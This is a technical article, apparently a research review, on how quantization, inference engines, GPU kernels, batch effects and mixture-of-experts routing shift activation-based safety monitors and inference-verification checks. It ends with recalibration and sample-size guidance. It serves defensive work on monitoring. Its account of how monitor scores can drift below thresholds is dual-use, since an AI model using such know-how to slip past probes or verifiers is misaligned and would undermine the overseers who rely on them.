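| Mistral-7B | 16-bit | 513 | 936 | 38 | 1,487 |
| Mistral-7B | 8-bit | 444 | 993 | 42 | 1,479 |
| Mistral-7B | 4-bit | 142 | 951 | 20 | 1,113 |

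At 8 bits, Llama-2-7B's total number of salient neurons fell by one. But the first block had 14 fewer and the other two had 13 more between them, so at least 27 neurons changed status. The number could be far higher, because gains and losses within a block offset each other. In Mistral-7B's first block, 4-bit quantization reduced the number of salient neurons by 72%. A change in a single neuron may explain some of these differences, because a neuron counts as salient only if its contribution is at least 80% of the largest. If the largest contribution grows, other neurons can fall below the cutoff without changing.

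Singh and Sajjad also counted pairs of neurons whose activations had a correlation above 0.8. Phi-2 had 907,352 such pairs at 16 bits, 17% fewer at 8 bits and 14% fewer at 4 bits. Llama-2-7B had 21,644 at 16 bits, 11% more at 8 bits and 8% more at 4 bits.

They conclude that they saw no drastic change that would discourage people from using quantization. That is a reasonable summary of the dead-neuron counts and most of the accuracy results, in which accuracy usually fell by 1% to 4%. But accuracy fell by 14% for the 4-bit Llama-2-7B on detecting toxic comments and by 17% for the 8-bit Phi-2 on classifying film reviews. Their conclusion doesn't contradict Duan's, because a quantized model can have about as many dead neurons as the original while many of its features respond less reliably.

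### Counting switches

To check whether a monitor based on one feature still works, its owner needs to run the same inputs through the original and quantized models and count the changes in each direction. Let a be the number of inputs on which the feature switches on after quantization, b the number on which it switches off, and N the total number of inputs. The share of inputs on which the feature is active changes by (a − b)/N, while the share of decisions that change is (a + b)/N.

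Suppose a monitor uses one feature, which is active on 100 of 10,000 harmless prompts at 16 bits. If quantization switches the feature on for 40 prompts and off for 40 others, 80 decisions change but the false positive rate stays at 1%. If it switches the feature on for 90 and off for 10, the rate rises to 1.8%. An average of this feature's activity over many inputs is therefore enough to check the false positive rate. An average over thousands of features or neurons can stay the same even when this feature's rate rises.

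## The same weights under different engines, kernels and batches

A probe's score can change even if the weights stay the same, because engines add up the same numbers in different orders. This usually changes the score much less than 4-bit rounding does. Software that reads the wrong activation can change it far more than either.

### Why the order of a sum matters

FP16, a common 16-bit floating-point format, keeps 11 significant binary digits, so between 2,048 and 4,096 it can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,049, which is halfway between 2,048 and 2,050, and the standard rule for ties rounds it back to 2,048. So (2,048 + 1) + 1 gives 2,048, but 2,048 + (1 + 1) gives 2,050. Bfloat16 keeps only 8 significant binary digits, so the same thing happens at 256.

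Engines limit the effect of addition order by adding in 32 bits and rounding only the total to 16. Two different orders then often give the same 16-bit result. But if their totals fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, the results differ by a full step, which in bfloat16 is 0.4% to 0.8% of the value.

### What determines the order

Each output of a matrix multiplication is a sum of thousands of products. A GPU routine, called a kernel, splits this sum into pieces, computes them in parallel and adds the partial sums. How it does this depends on several things:

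- **GPU type.** The multiplication circuits add a fixed number of products at once. On NVIDIA's A100, the number is eight for bfloat16, according to Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*.
- **Kernel.** The software library picks a kernel based on the sizes of the matrices and the number format, and a new version of the library may pick a different one.
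- **Batch size.** The engine stacks the tokens of all current requests into one matrix, so an extra request changes the matrix's size and possibly the kernel.
- **Tensor parallelism.** This splits single weight matrices over several GPUs. Each GPU may then compute only part of a sum, and the engine adds the parts.

This doesn't make the results random. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got the same bits every time. Answers from a shared server vary mainly because the batch size changes with the number of other people using the server.

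He's remedy is a set of batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order for every batch size. With these kernels, a prompt that had produced 80 different completions produced only one, according to a summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 61.5% for the original kernels and 34% for the version in SGLang, another inference engine. Cankaya puts the original's slowdown at only about 20%, so the two figures for the original presumably measure different things.

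Someone who runs a model locally for one user always uses a batch size of one. But they may well have set the monitor's threshold by running a thousand prompts in large batches, because that is faster. Scoring those prompts one at a time would avoid the mismatch.

### Conditions for identical results

Cankaya tested what it takes to get bit-identical results from vLLM and Transformers without any special settings. Repeated runs matched exactly when these conditions stayed fixed:

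- the GPU model, though not the individual card;
- the versions of the engine, PyTorch and CUDA (NVIDIA's GPU software), and the attention routine;
- the quantization format and its kernel;
- the degree of tensor parallelism;
- the batch size.

The text of the other requests in a batch made no difference. Pipeline parallelism made no difference either, because it gives each GPU whole layers and so doesn't split sums across GPUs. During prompt processing, batch size stopped mattering once prompts exceeded about 4,000 tokens, because the library then used the same kernels regardless of batch size.

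Qwen3-8B gave identical results on every run with AWQ weights, and so did its GPTQ copy with vLLM's Marlin kernel. When Cankaya switched Marlin off, vLLM used its ExLlama kernel instead, and repeated runs of the same GPTQ copy gave different results. In the ExLlama kernel, parallel threads add their partial sums to the same memory location in whatever order they finish. A monitor could therefore give the same prompt different scores on different runs, depending on a kernel setting that the model file doesn't record.

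Software updates can also change activations. The hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B differed by 1–5% between CUDA 11.8 and 12.1, and the error accumulated through the layers. Lin and Sun measured errors of about that size for Q8_0 files on two base models. Moving from CUDA 12.8 to 12.9 on an A100 changed nothing.

In Cankaya's rough ranking of the sources of difference, quantization format and numerical precision have the largest effects, followed by the attention routine and then the GPU model. Batch size, tensor parallelism and whether the model is processing a prompt or generating text have the smallest.

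Changing hardware barely affected Shire and Kim's false positive rate or Rathmayr and colleagues' scores. Neither result covers a library update that moves hidden states by 5%, so it would be sensible to check the false positive rate after such an update.

### Experts that switch

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer can have many feed-forward blocks, called experts. A small router scores the experts for each token, and the layer runs only the k experts with the highest scores and adds their outputs, weighted by score. If two experts nearly tie for kth place, a tiny change in the scores can change which one runs.

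Suppose a layer uses one expert per token and multiplies that expert's output by its score. Expert A has a score of 0.3001 and outputs (3, 0), while expert B has a score of 0.3000 and outputs (−1, 2). The layer chooses A and adds about 0.9 to the first coordinate of the hidden state. If rounding raises B's score by 0.0002, the layer chooses B and adds about −0.3 instead. The two results differ by 1.2, which is 6,000 times the change in the score.

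*Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) compared the experts chosen by a model's training engine with those chosen by its inference engine. The choices differed in about 10% of cases, counting each token at each layer as one case. If these differences were independent, 98.5% of tokens in a model with 40 mixture-of-experts layers would have at least one changed expert. The paper also identifies routing as the main reason the two engines disagree more on mixture-of-experts models than on dense models, which have no router.

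Most of these switches probably have a smaller effect than the one in the example. When a model uses several experts per token, a near-tie affects the last one chosen, which has the smallest weight. A monitor that averages over tokens also reduces the effect of each switch, but one that raises an alarm on any single token does not.

To check whether expert switches explain a change in a monitor's scores, its owner can record the experts chosen in both engines and the gap between the last expert chosen and the next in line. A small gap means the choice could easily change. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) records both the experts and the gap when comparing Transformers and vLLM with identical bfloat16 weights and input tokens. *Measuring and Reducing Cross-Vendor Mismatch in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar gap, measured in probabilities.

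Expert choices can still be reproducible under fixed conditions. In Cankaya's repeated runs, several mixture-of-experts models, including Qwen3-30B-A3B and GLM-4.6, gave bit-identical output probabilities. Kimi-K2-Thinking's probabilities varied between runs, and Cankaya traced the variation to the model's 4-bit kernel.

### How 8-bit rounding enlarges batch effects

LLM.int8(), the 8-bit format of bitsandbytes, rounds the inputs to each matrix multiplication to 8 bits, except for outlier channels, which it keeps at 16 bits. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, compared the effect of this quantization with that of rearranging a batch. They gave six models with under 2 billion parameters the same 500 HaluEval items in four batch arrangements. Each item is a choice between a correct and a hallucinated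 answer. They also tested three of the models with and without padding, the filler tokens that make all the texts in a batch the same length. The table gives the share of answers that changed.

| Change | 16-bit | LLM.int8() | NF4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rearranging the batch | At most 0.6% | 0.8–6.4% | At most 0.4% |
| Adding padding | At most 0.4% | 2.2–5.6% | At most 0.2% |

Rerunning a batch in the same arrangement changed no answers. Rearranging the 8-bit batch changed some, and their number ranged across models from 57% to 119% of the number changed by quantizing from 16 to 8 bits, exceeding it in two models. If a researcher compares answers from 16-bit and 8-bit copies run in different batches, much of the apparent quantization damage could be a batch effect.

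Overall refusal rates were much more stable than individual answers. When Abbas and colleagues shuffled 520 harmful requests to SmolLM2-1.7B, the refusal label changed for 35 of the 8-bit responses and only one of the 16-bit ones. Of those 35, 15 were refusals only in the original order and 20 only in the shuffled order, so the changes mostly cancelled out. Going from 16 to 8 bits raised the refusal rate by 9.2 percentage points in one order and 10.0 in the other. A monitor's false positive rate may be similarly stable, although Abbas and colleagues measured answers rather than activations.

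Rounding explains why the 8-bit copy is so sensitive. Suppose an activation, measured in rounding steps, is 2.4999 in one batch and 2.5001 in another. These round to 2 and 3, so the difference grows 5,000-fold. Few values are that close to a boundary, but a model rounds thousands per token in every layer. When Abbas and colleagues kept nearly all activations in 16 bits, the batch effect fell to the 16-bit level. NF4 rounds only weights, so it doesn't have this problem.

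The percentages may be lower for larger models because they are less often close to undecided between two answers. Abbas and colleagues didn't test GGUF files either, but llama.cpp's routines that round activations to 8 bits could plausibly have the same sensitivity.

### When integers remove the variation

Rounding to eight-bit integers can also make results more reproducible. Adding integers involves no rounding, so the order of addition doesn't matter as long as the total fits in the available bits. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026), in *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, tested this on ARM-based Raspberry Pi computers. They used three image classifiers (a small convolutional network, MobileNetV2 and ResNet50V2) and no language models.

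Switching between two sets of kernels on the same processor changed the small network's 32-bit floating-point output on all 1,000 test images, but didn't change any of the predicted labels. The 8-bit version produced bit-identical outputs with both sets of kernels and on all four computers. The two larger networks, also in 8 bits, produced identical outputs on two processor types that appear to use different multiplication instructions.

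On some processors, integer arithmetic can give different totals under different kernels. An instruction on many Intel and AMD (x86) processors adds two products at a time and caps each sum at 32,767. For example, 200 × 90 + 210 × 90 should be 36,900 but becomes 32,767. The total then depends on which products the kernel pairs. Newer x86 processors have an instruction that avoids the cap.

LLM.int8() behaves so differently because the values it rounds have already diverged slightly. In the image networks, every layer passes 8-bit integers to the next, so two kernels always start from identical numbers. When Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra rounded only the small network's input, the first convolution matched exactly but the second diverged again. A language model in LLM.int8() still computes its attention and normalisation in floating point, so small differences arise between the integer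 steps, and the next rounding can enlarge them. GGUF arithmetic also scales each block in floating point.

### A cache effect too large to be rounding

Recomputing the attention keys and values at every step, instead of caching them, gives the same result in exact arithmetic but can change the order of the sums. In *The Illusion of Equivalence*, Chodavarapu and Xu (2026) compared the two methods in FP16 on GSM8K. They reported that, at the second step of generation, the cosine similarity between the first layer's hidden states with and without the cache was 0.015 for Mistral-7B and 0.49 for LLaMA-2-7B.

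Rounding in one layer can't plausibly produce a cosine of 0.015. A cosine that low means the vectors are almost at right angles, which requires an error about as long as the vector itself. Chodavarapu and Xu measured an average relative rounding error of 0.036% in the sums, which is almost 3,000 times smaller. Even with 4-bit weights, the average cosine in the final layer of the Llama model in *DECK* was 0.98.

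A more likely explanation is that the compared hidden states came from different tokens or positions. Each method generated its own text, and the paper doesn't mention giving both the same token before comparing hidden states. In most runs, the texts differed from the first generated token. Two different tokens can easily have nearly perpendicular hidden states after one layer.

Even the early difference in the text is strange, because Chodavarapu and Xu report that both methods produce identical hidden states for the prompt. If the model always picks the most likely token, identical states should lead to the same first token, so they may have misaligned the two runs.

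The jump in drift at the next layer also suggests a misalignment. The length of the difference vector rose from 3.45 to 362 in LLaMA-2-7B and from 26 to 902 in Mistral. Massive activations appear abruptly in early layers on only a few tokens, so comparing a token that has one with a token that doesn't would produce this kind of jump.

The control experiment found much smaller differences than the main experiment. In the main experiment, the generated texts differed in all 31,500 pairs of runs, and the average KL divergence between the predicted distributions was above 10. The control compared FP16 with 32-bit arithmetic over 32 steps. The FP16 runs had an average divergence of about 0.11 and a flip rate of about 1%, and the flips disappeared with 32-bit arithmetic. These results support the claim that caching in FP16 occasionally changes a token, but the cosine of 0.015 is not a reliable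 estimate of how far a cache moves a monitor's activations.

A fair test would use teacher forcing, which gives both methods the same tokens regardless of what the model would have chosen, and compare the same position at each step. Cankaya used teacher forcing when comparing generation across hardware and batch sizes.

### Reading a different activation

A monitor can have the same kind of problem when its owner moves it to another engine. Suppose a layer receives the hidden state (2, 4, 0, 0) and adds an update of (1, 0, 0, 0), and a probe uses only the first coordinate. Its score depends on whether the software passes it the layer's input, the update or their sum, whose first coordinates are 2, 1 and 3.

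| What the software reads | Vector | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden state before the layer | (2, 4, 0, 0) | 2 |
| Update alone | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 |
| Hidden state after the layer | (3, 4, 0, 0) | 3 |
| Same, divided by its root mean square | (1.2, 1.6, 0, 0) | 1.2 |

If the owner set a threshold of 2.5 on the hidden state after the layer, the other three readings would all miss this input. It is easy to read from the wrong place by mistake. In Transformers, the list of hidden states starts with the embeddings, so entry 15 is the output of the 15th layer. Python code that attaches to layer number 15 reads the 16th, because the layers are numbered from zero. For Llama-type models, only the last entry in the list has passed through the final normalisation. In vLLM, a Llama layer returns its latest feed-forward output separately from the rest of the residual stream, and the two must be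 added to get the hidden state.

A different prompt format can also change the score. Chat templates often end with a marker that opens the model's turn. If one engine adds it and another doesn't, a last-token probe reads a different token in each. A missing beginning-of-text token is another mismatch, and may have caused Duan's high perplexities for Gemma-2-2B. Comparing the token IDs that the two engines receive, rather than the visible text, would reveal both problems.

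The monitor may also receive different sets of tokens during prompt processing and generation. The engine computes hidden states for many tokens at once while reading a prompt, but for one new token at a time during generation. The final generated token may never get a hidden state, because the engine doesn't need to feed it back into the model. If the engine reuses a cached prompt, it doesn't recompute hidden states for the cached tokens, so a probe that averages over the prompt would average only the uncached part.

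vLLM makes these problems harder to spot, because its public interface gives access only to output probabilities. Cankaya notes that developers can attach their own code to the internal model, but that such code breaks easily between versions and doesn't work with CUDA graphs, which speed up inference by replaying a recorded sequence of GPU operations.

The best time to look for these mistakes is before quantizing anything. The monitor's owner can run the 16-bit model in both engines on the same token IDs, one prompt at a time, and compare hidden states at the same layer and position. Even a 5% error at right angles to the hidden state leaves a cosine similarity of 0.999, so if a dense model gives 0.5, the software is almost certainly reading the wrong vector.

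## Inference verification: thresholds set across GPUs and tested on quantized models

Many people use open-weights models through a hosting company and can't see whether the company runs the original weights or a cheaper quantized copy. Inference verification means checking this from outside. An auditor has to accept the small differences that GPUs and engines cause but detect the ones that quantization causes, so studies measure both on the same text.

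*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) treats inference verification as a hypothesis test. The auditor feeds the prompt and the provider's finished answer to a trusted copy of the model, which processes all the tokens in one pass instead of generating them again. The auditor then scores the difference between the two runs. The null hypothesis is that this difference is only harmless numerical noise. If the score is above a threshold, the auditor concludes that the provider changed something, such as the weights, the precision or the sampling settings. The auditor sets the threshold from runs known to be honest.

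### Two ways to compress activations

Comparing complete hidden states would require the provider to send about 262 KB for every 32 tokens of Llama-3.1-8B. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, reduce this to 258 bytes:

1. The provider takes the final-layer hidden states of 32 tokens and finds the 128 largest activations.
2. It computes a polynomial that gives the right activation at each of those 128 positions, and sends the coefficients.
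3. The auditor runs the same text, finds the 128 largest activations in that run, and evaluates the provider's polynomial at their positions.
4. The auditor compares the polynomial's values with its own activations.

For example, suppose the activations are (8, 2, 1, 1) and the provider keeps the largest two. In arithmetic modulo 11, the polynomial 5x + 3 gives 8 at position 1 and 2 at position 2, so the provider sends the coefficients 5 and 3. If the auditor's largest activations are at positions 1 and 3 instead, the polynomial gives 7 at position 3. This is unlikely to match the auditor's value there, so comparing values usually reveals a difference in positions too.

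TOPLOC compares the exponents and mantissas of the values separately. The exponent of a floating-point number gives its power of two, and the mantissa gives its position between that power and the next, a range that bfloat16 divides into 128 steps. The limits for bfloat16 are 38 mismatched exponents out of 128 and, where the exponents match, a mean mantissa difference of 10 steps and a median of 8. Ten steps are 4% to 8% of an activation's value.

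Activation-DiFR, the method of Karvonen and colleagues, compares hidden states along random directions instead of by their largest coordinates. The provider and the auditor generate the same k × D matrix P from a shared random seed, where D is the length of a hidden state and k is much smaller. The rows of P have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. The provider sends f = Pa for its hidden state a, and the auditor computes f̂ = Pâ for its own. The score for that token is the distance |f − f̂|, which the auditor averages over several tokens.

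With D = 4 and k = 2, the rows of the random matrix might be ½(1, 1, 1, 1) and ½(1, −1, 1, −1). The hidden state (8, 2, 1, 1) then becomes (6, 3). If the auditor gets (8.2, 1.8, 1, 1), its projection is (6, 3.2), so the distance is 0.2, compared with 0.28 between the full vectors. On average over random matrices, projection multiplies the squared distance by k/D. With D = 4,096 and k = 8, an error of length 10 would typically give a distance of about 0.44. An error perpendicular to every row would give a distance of zero, but this is very unlikely with random rows.

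Both methods would flag a QuaRot copy even before any rounding, because rotation changes the largest coordinates and the projections.

### Engine noise next to quantization drift

Karvonen and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B on 2,000 chat prompts, with answers of up to 512 tokens. The auditor ran vLLM in bfloat16 on an H200, a newer NVIDIA GPU than the A100. The honest runs used the same weights on other hardware or in Transformers. The changed runs included 4-bit weights and an attention cache in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format. The 4-bit copies came from bitsandbytes, except for that of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which was a ready-made file with 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations.

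A second method, Token-DiFR, gives the clearest figures on the size of the noise and needs only the answer's tokens. If the provider and the auditor use the same sampling seed, they should nearly always choose the same token. When they don't, the score is the margin by which the auditor's choice outscores the provider's. The table gives the share of tokens that matched and the 99th percentile of the margin.

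| Provider's run | Llama-3.1-8B: matched | Margin | Qwen3-30B-A3B: matched | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| vLLM, one H200 (same as auditor) | 99% | 0 | 99.9% | 0 |
| vLLM, four H200s | 99% | 0 | 98% | 0.10 |
| vLLM, one A100 | 99% | 0 | 97% | 0.61 |
| vLLM, four A100s | 99% | 0 | 98% | 0.10 |
| Transformers, one H200 | 99% | 0 | 95% | 2.26 |
| FP8 cache | 97% | 0.24 | 96% | 0.52 |
| 4-bit weights | 92% | 1.04 | 93% | 1.35 |

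For Llama, the harmless variation is tiny compared with the effect of quantization. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, switching from vLLM to Transformers had roughly as large an effect as using 4-bit weights. The margin is larger for Transformers, but it leaves out tokens that the auditor's sampling filter would have excluded, which were more common with 4-bit weights (1.1% compared with 0.2%).

The divergence plausibly arises because the engines route some tokens to different experts, although Karvonen and colleagues can't tell whether the architecture or the software is responsible. GPU type doesn't fully explain it either, since a single A100 diverged much more than four A100s did. These differences are in chosen tokens, not in a probe's scores, but someone who trains a probe on a mixture-of-experts model in Transformers and deploys it in vLLM should test the change of engine as carefully as the change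 of precision.

### Detection from a few tokens

Activations reveal a changed model much sooner than tokens do, because they differ even when both runs produce the same token. The next table shows Activation-DiFR's results on Qwen3-30B-A3B, the noisiest of the three models, with honest runs from both A100s and H200s. Karvonen and colleagues also report an AUC restricted to false positive rates below 1%. The "caught" columns convert this AUC into the average share of changed runs detected in that range, assuming it was rescaled in the usual way so that chance is 0.5.

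| Tokens | 4-bit weights: AUC | Caught | FP8 cache: AUC | Caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.9911 | 33% | 0.9206 | 3% |
| 2 | 0.9997 | 97% | 0.9507 | 15% |
| 4 | 1.0000 | 100% | 0.9836 | 40% |
| 8 | 1.0000 | 100% | 0.9982 | 86% |
| 16 | 1.0000 | 100% | 1.0000 | 99.7% |

The second row is the paper's main result, an AUC above 0.999 from two tokens. In the first row, the detector has an AUC of 0.99 but misses two thirds of the changed runs at false positive rates below 1%, so a high AUC is not enough to show that a monitor works well at low false positive rates. Reliably detecting an FP8 cache takes 16 to 20 tokens in this setting.

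Two tokens from the same answer may carry less information than the table suggests. The tests drew tokens at random from a whole run, so a batch usually mixed tokens from unrelated answers. Neighbouring tokens in one answer share most of their context, so their errors are probably correlated.

### What a pooled threshold costs

Pooled calibration means setting a threshold using scores from several acceptable configurations, so an auditor doesn't need to know which GPU the provider uses. *TAO* (2025), another verification method, similarly sets thresholds for single operations by taking the largest error percentiles over inputs and devices, then adding a safety margin.

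Karvonen and colleagues found that pooling barely reduced Token-DiFR's performance on the two 8-billion-parameter models. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it widened the range of honest scores enough to hide small changes, such as a sampling temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. Adding the Transformers runs to the pool made even the FP8 cache hard to detect. They left those runs out of their main analysis because they considered the divergence too large to call harmless. Since the weights were the same, excluding the runs was a judgment about how much divergence the auditor will tolerate.

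Mismatched hardware increases the data needed for detection even without the Transformers library. To detect an FP8 cache on Qwen3-30B-A3B with a restricted AUC of 0.9999, Activation-DiFR needed 0.375 bytes per token when the provider also used an H200, but 30 bytes per token when the provider used an A100.

One result in the same tests suggests that the pool consists of distinct groups rather than one wide spread of noise. Activation-DiFR gave runs with the wrong sampling seed an AUC of about 0.87, although the seed doesn't affect the activations for a given text. Those runs used one H200, as did the auditor and one of the four pooled configurations. If their scores were indistinguishable from that quarter of the pool and completely separate from the rest, the AUC would be 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.875. The classifier was apparently detecting the hardware, probably because runs on matching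 hardware agreed with the auditor unusually well. The restricted AUC was about 0.51, so almost none of these runs would be flagged at a low false positive rate.

*Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) found the same kind of regularity in the text alone. In tests with four engines, six attention routines and three types of hardware, its method identified the engine, attention routine and GPU from prompts and responses, without errors at temperature zero. Engine noise is therefore at least partly systematic, so averaging over many prompts won't necessarily remove its effect on a monitor's scores.

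### TOPLOC's single threshold

Karvonen and colleagues criticise TOPLOC for using one set of thresholds for all models, which they say misses small changes such as quantization. Ong and colleagues report that TOPLOC detected changes of model, prompt and precision with 100% accuracy and no false alarms across different GPUs, tensor-parallel setups and attention routines. The two accounts are compatible because TOPLOC's precision test compared 32-bit floating point with bfloat16. Ong and colleagues also acknowledge that their margin for FP8 is small and that they didn't test compression of the attention cache.

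Some quantized copies could easily pass a check with a tolerance of 4% to 8% per activation. Lin and Sun measured an overall error of only 6% for the Q4_K_M copy of Qwen3-8B-Base on MMLU, and the largest activations may well have smaller relative errors.

The problem is TOPLOC's threshold, not its fingerprint. Karvonen and colleagues fitted a classifier to TOPLOC's scores for each model, and it detected 4-bit weights almost perfectly within a few tokens. Activation-DiFR's remaining advantage was needing 25% to 75% less data for the same accuracy.

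Loose limits are useful when a run uses many kinds of GPU. Prime Intellect, which developed TOPLOC, says it used a second version of it to check a run with more than 1,250 GPUs, from consumer 4090s to H200s. Across such varied hardware, limits tight enough to catch every 8-bit copy might reject many honest contributors.

### Why a safety monitor needs the opposite

A verifier should detect any change in the model, whereas a safety monitor's score should depend on the input and not on the model's precision. A verifier also compares two runs on the same text, so differences between texts cancel out, but they remain when a monitor compares one prompt's score with a threshold set on other prompts.

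A verifier can therefore easily detect a shift that is too small to affect a monitor's results. Near-perfect detection of 4-bit weights, whether by a verifier or by Izawa and colleagues' bit-width classifiers, doesn't mean that existing monitors fail on those weights.

A monitor's owner could still use a verifier to detect when a deployed system has changed and the monitor's threshold needs checking, but an alarm wouldn't reveal the cause. When Karvonen and colleagues tested five public providers of Llama-3.1-8B, three diverged clearly from the 16-bit reference. Two of those used an older chat template and system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference.

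Pooling causes a different problem in a monitor. In the example below, scores for harmless inputs average 0 on system A and 0.5 on system B, with a standard deviation of 1 on both. Scores for harmful inputs average 2 points higher, with the same standard deviation.

| Threshold | A: false positives | A: harmful inputs caught | B: false positives | B: harmful inputs caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
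| Set on A | 1.0% | 37% | 3.4% | 57% |
| Set on equal numbers of scores from both | 0.4% | 26% | 1.6% | 44% |
| High enough for both | 0.2% | 20% | 1.0% | 37% |
| Set separately on each | 1.0% | 37% | 1.0% | 37% |

The pooled threshold gives the intended 1% false-positive rate on average across the two systems, but not on either one. If it is raised until both systems are at or below 1%, system A loses almost half its detections. Pooling makes sense for a developer who publishes a monitor without knowing where people will run it, but someone who knows their system should calibrate on that system alone.

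### Recalibrating a monitor

The verifier's method of running identical text through two systems is also a good way to diagnose a monitor. Its owner can proceed as follows:

1. Collect harmless and harmful prompts that played no part in training the probe, and split the harmless ones into a calibration set and a test set.
2. Run every prompt through the reference model and the deployed system with the same token IDs, and save both scores.
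3. Compare the two scores for each prompt.
4. Set a new threshold on the deployed system's scores for the harmless calibration set.
5. Measure the false positive rate on the harmless test set and the detection rate on the harmful prompts.

If the monitor reads the model's answers, both systems should receive the same finished answers in step 2, so that the comparison doesn't mix drift in the activations with differences in the text. The owner should then repeat steps 4 and 5 on answers that the deployed system generated itself.

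The paired scores show whether a new threshold will be enough:

| Difference between paired scores | Likely effect | What to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About the same for every prompt | Ranking intact, old threshold wrong | Reset the threshold |
| Proportional to the score | Ranking intact, old threshold usually wrong | Reset the threshold |
| Scattered widely | Ranking worse | Reset the threshold, then consider refitting the probe |
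| Large for a few prompts only | Depends on the cause | Inspect those prompts and the tokens behind their scores |
| Harmful scores fall, harmless ones don't | Signal weaker | Refit the probe or use more bits |

Scatter makes harmful inputs harder to distinguish from harmless ones, and a new threshold can't fix that. If quantization adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the scores on system A, the false positive rate at the old threshold rises from 1% to 1.9%. Resetting the threshold brings it back to 1%, but the monitor then catches only 30% of harmful inputs, down from 37% before quantization. Step 5 therefore has to include harmful prompts.

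Someone whose machine can't hold the 16-bit model can skip the comparison and still do steps 4 and 5, which need only the deployed system. They will get a valid threshold but won't know why the old one failed.

### How many harmless prompts

If a monitor's true false positive rate is p, the rate measured on n independent harmless prompts has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

If the true alarm rate is 1%, the standard error of the measured rate is 0.31 percentage points with 1,000 prompts and 0.10 with 10,000. If 10 of 1,000 prompts raise an alarm, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%, and if 100 of 10,000 do, it runs from about 0.8% to 1.2%. Near-duplicate prompts add less information than distinct ones, so a set of rewordings needs to be larger.

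The threshold has the same uncertainty because it also comes from a sample. A threshold set at the tenth-highest of 1,000 harmless scores has a true false positive rate of 1% on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 points. Testing it on another 1,000 harmless prompts adds a second error of the same size. The test could easily produce from 3 to 20 alarms even if nothing is wrong, so 17 alarms on a quantized model may be due to chance rather than quantization.

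Running the same prompts on two systems and pairing the results gives a more precise estimate of the change between them. Suppose 10 of 1,000 harmless prompts raise an alarm on the reference model and 18 of 1,000 on the deployed one, at the same threshold. The standard error of this 0.8-point increase is about 0.5 points if the two runs used unrelated prompts. It falls to about 0.3 points if they used the same prompts, and nine raised an alarm only on the deployed model while one did so only on the reference model.

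Measuring the average shift in the scores takes far fewer prompts than measuring the tail. If paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.2, 100 prompts are enough to estimate the average shift to within about 0.02. The owner can check a small sample after each update and collect the thousands of prompts needed to measure the tail only when the average has moved.

Measuring the detection rate requires a separate sample of harmful prompts. With 200 prompts and a true detection rate of 90%, the standard error is 2.1 points, so the test would reveal a fall to 80% but probably not a fall to 88%.
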